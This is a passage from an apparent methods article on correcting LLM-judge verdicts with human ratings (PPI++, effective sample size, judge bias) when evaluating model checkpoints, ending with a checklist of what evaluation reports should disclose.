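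In this example, using the judge makes the estimate less precise. The human ratings alone give 54% with a narrower margin of 5.6 points. The judge's verdicts correlate with the people's at only 0.29, so the full correction adds more noise than it removes.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

corrected rate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on the 5,000 − judge's rate on the 300)

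A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.29, which gives 53.7% with a margin of 5.4 points. Compared with using human ratings alone, the 5,000 extra verdicts narrow the margin by only 0.2 points.

### How many human ratings does this take?

The saving depends on ρ², the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives this formula for the number of human ratings that would be equally precise on their own:

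equivalent human ratings = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

In this formula, n is the number of pairs that people rated and N is the total number of pairs. In the example, ρ² is about 0.08, so 300 human ratings and 5,300 judged pairs are equivalent to about 326 human ratings. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, where it increases the effective number of human ratings by roughly half. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using.

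Arawjo advises at least 30 human ratings for each condition and treats 15 as the absolute minimum. Samples of this size help the correction work properly but are far too small to detect a modest gain. With 30 human ratings alone, the margin of error is about 18 points.

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates how many human ratings a study needs for a chosen level of precision. If human ratings alone would require n\*, adding pairs assessed by an LLM judge can't reduce that number below n\* × (1 − ρ²). When ρ² is 0.7, a study that would otherwise need 200 human ratings needs 65 if the judge assesses 2,000 pairs, and at least 60 however many pairs the judge assesses.

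Suppose people prefer the new checkpoint 54% of the time. Using human ratings alone, the developer would need people to rate about 1,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this preference. Adding the judge in the example would lower that number only to about 1,100, no matter how many pairs the judge rated. A judge with a ρ² of 0.7 could lower it to about 370 at best.

Kim also shows that developers can save some effort by collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. This might mean rating a larger share of the stories than of the advice. The saving is at most about 13% in Kim's examples, and the analysis must account for the different sampling rates.

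For some kinds of writing, readers disagree too much for any judge to save much effort. If both the judge and the readers choose each checkpoint about half the time, ρ equals twice their rate of agreement minus 1. The judge must then match individual readers on about 82% of pairs to reach a ρ² of 0.4. Readers of the reasoning models' stories disagreed so much that even a perfect judge would have matched them only about 64% of the time, which gives a ρ² of 0.08 and means the judge could replace no more than 8% of the human ratings.

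Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human ratings needed by more than half. A developer testing its best model may face this limit because no stronger judge is available.

The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with people, because the judge can agree with them on most pairs and still favor one checkpoint on the rest. In one of Arawjo's simulations with a strongly biased judge, Cohen's kappa was 0.81, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement. Yet about 37% of tests on the judge's uncorrected verdicts found a difference that didn't exist, compared with the intended 5%. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt after comparing its verdicts with the human ratings used for the correction. The judge would then look more accurate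 on those pairs than it is on the others.

### What a report of transfer should disclose

- **Training:** the starting checkpoint, every difference in data and rewards, the number of runs, and the change in mathematics and coding scores.
- **Prompts:** how the developer chose them, with separate results for writing and advice, and any tests or model variants left out of the report.
- **Responses:** typical length and formatting for each checkpoint, and the share of responses that were unfinished.
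- **Judges:** exact versions and prompts, known links to the model or its reward model, each judge's result, and how often reversing the order changed the verdict.
- **Rewriting:** win rates before and after, the instructions used, and how often the content changed.
- **Readers:** who they were, how the developer sampled the pairs they rated, how much they agreed, and the result for each group.
- **Correction:** the judge's raw win rate, the human win rate, the corrected rate with its margin of error, and ρ².
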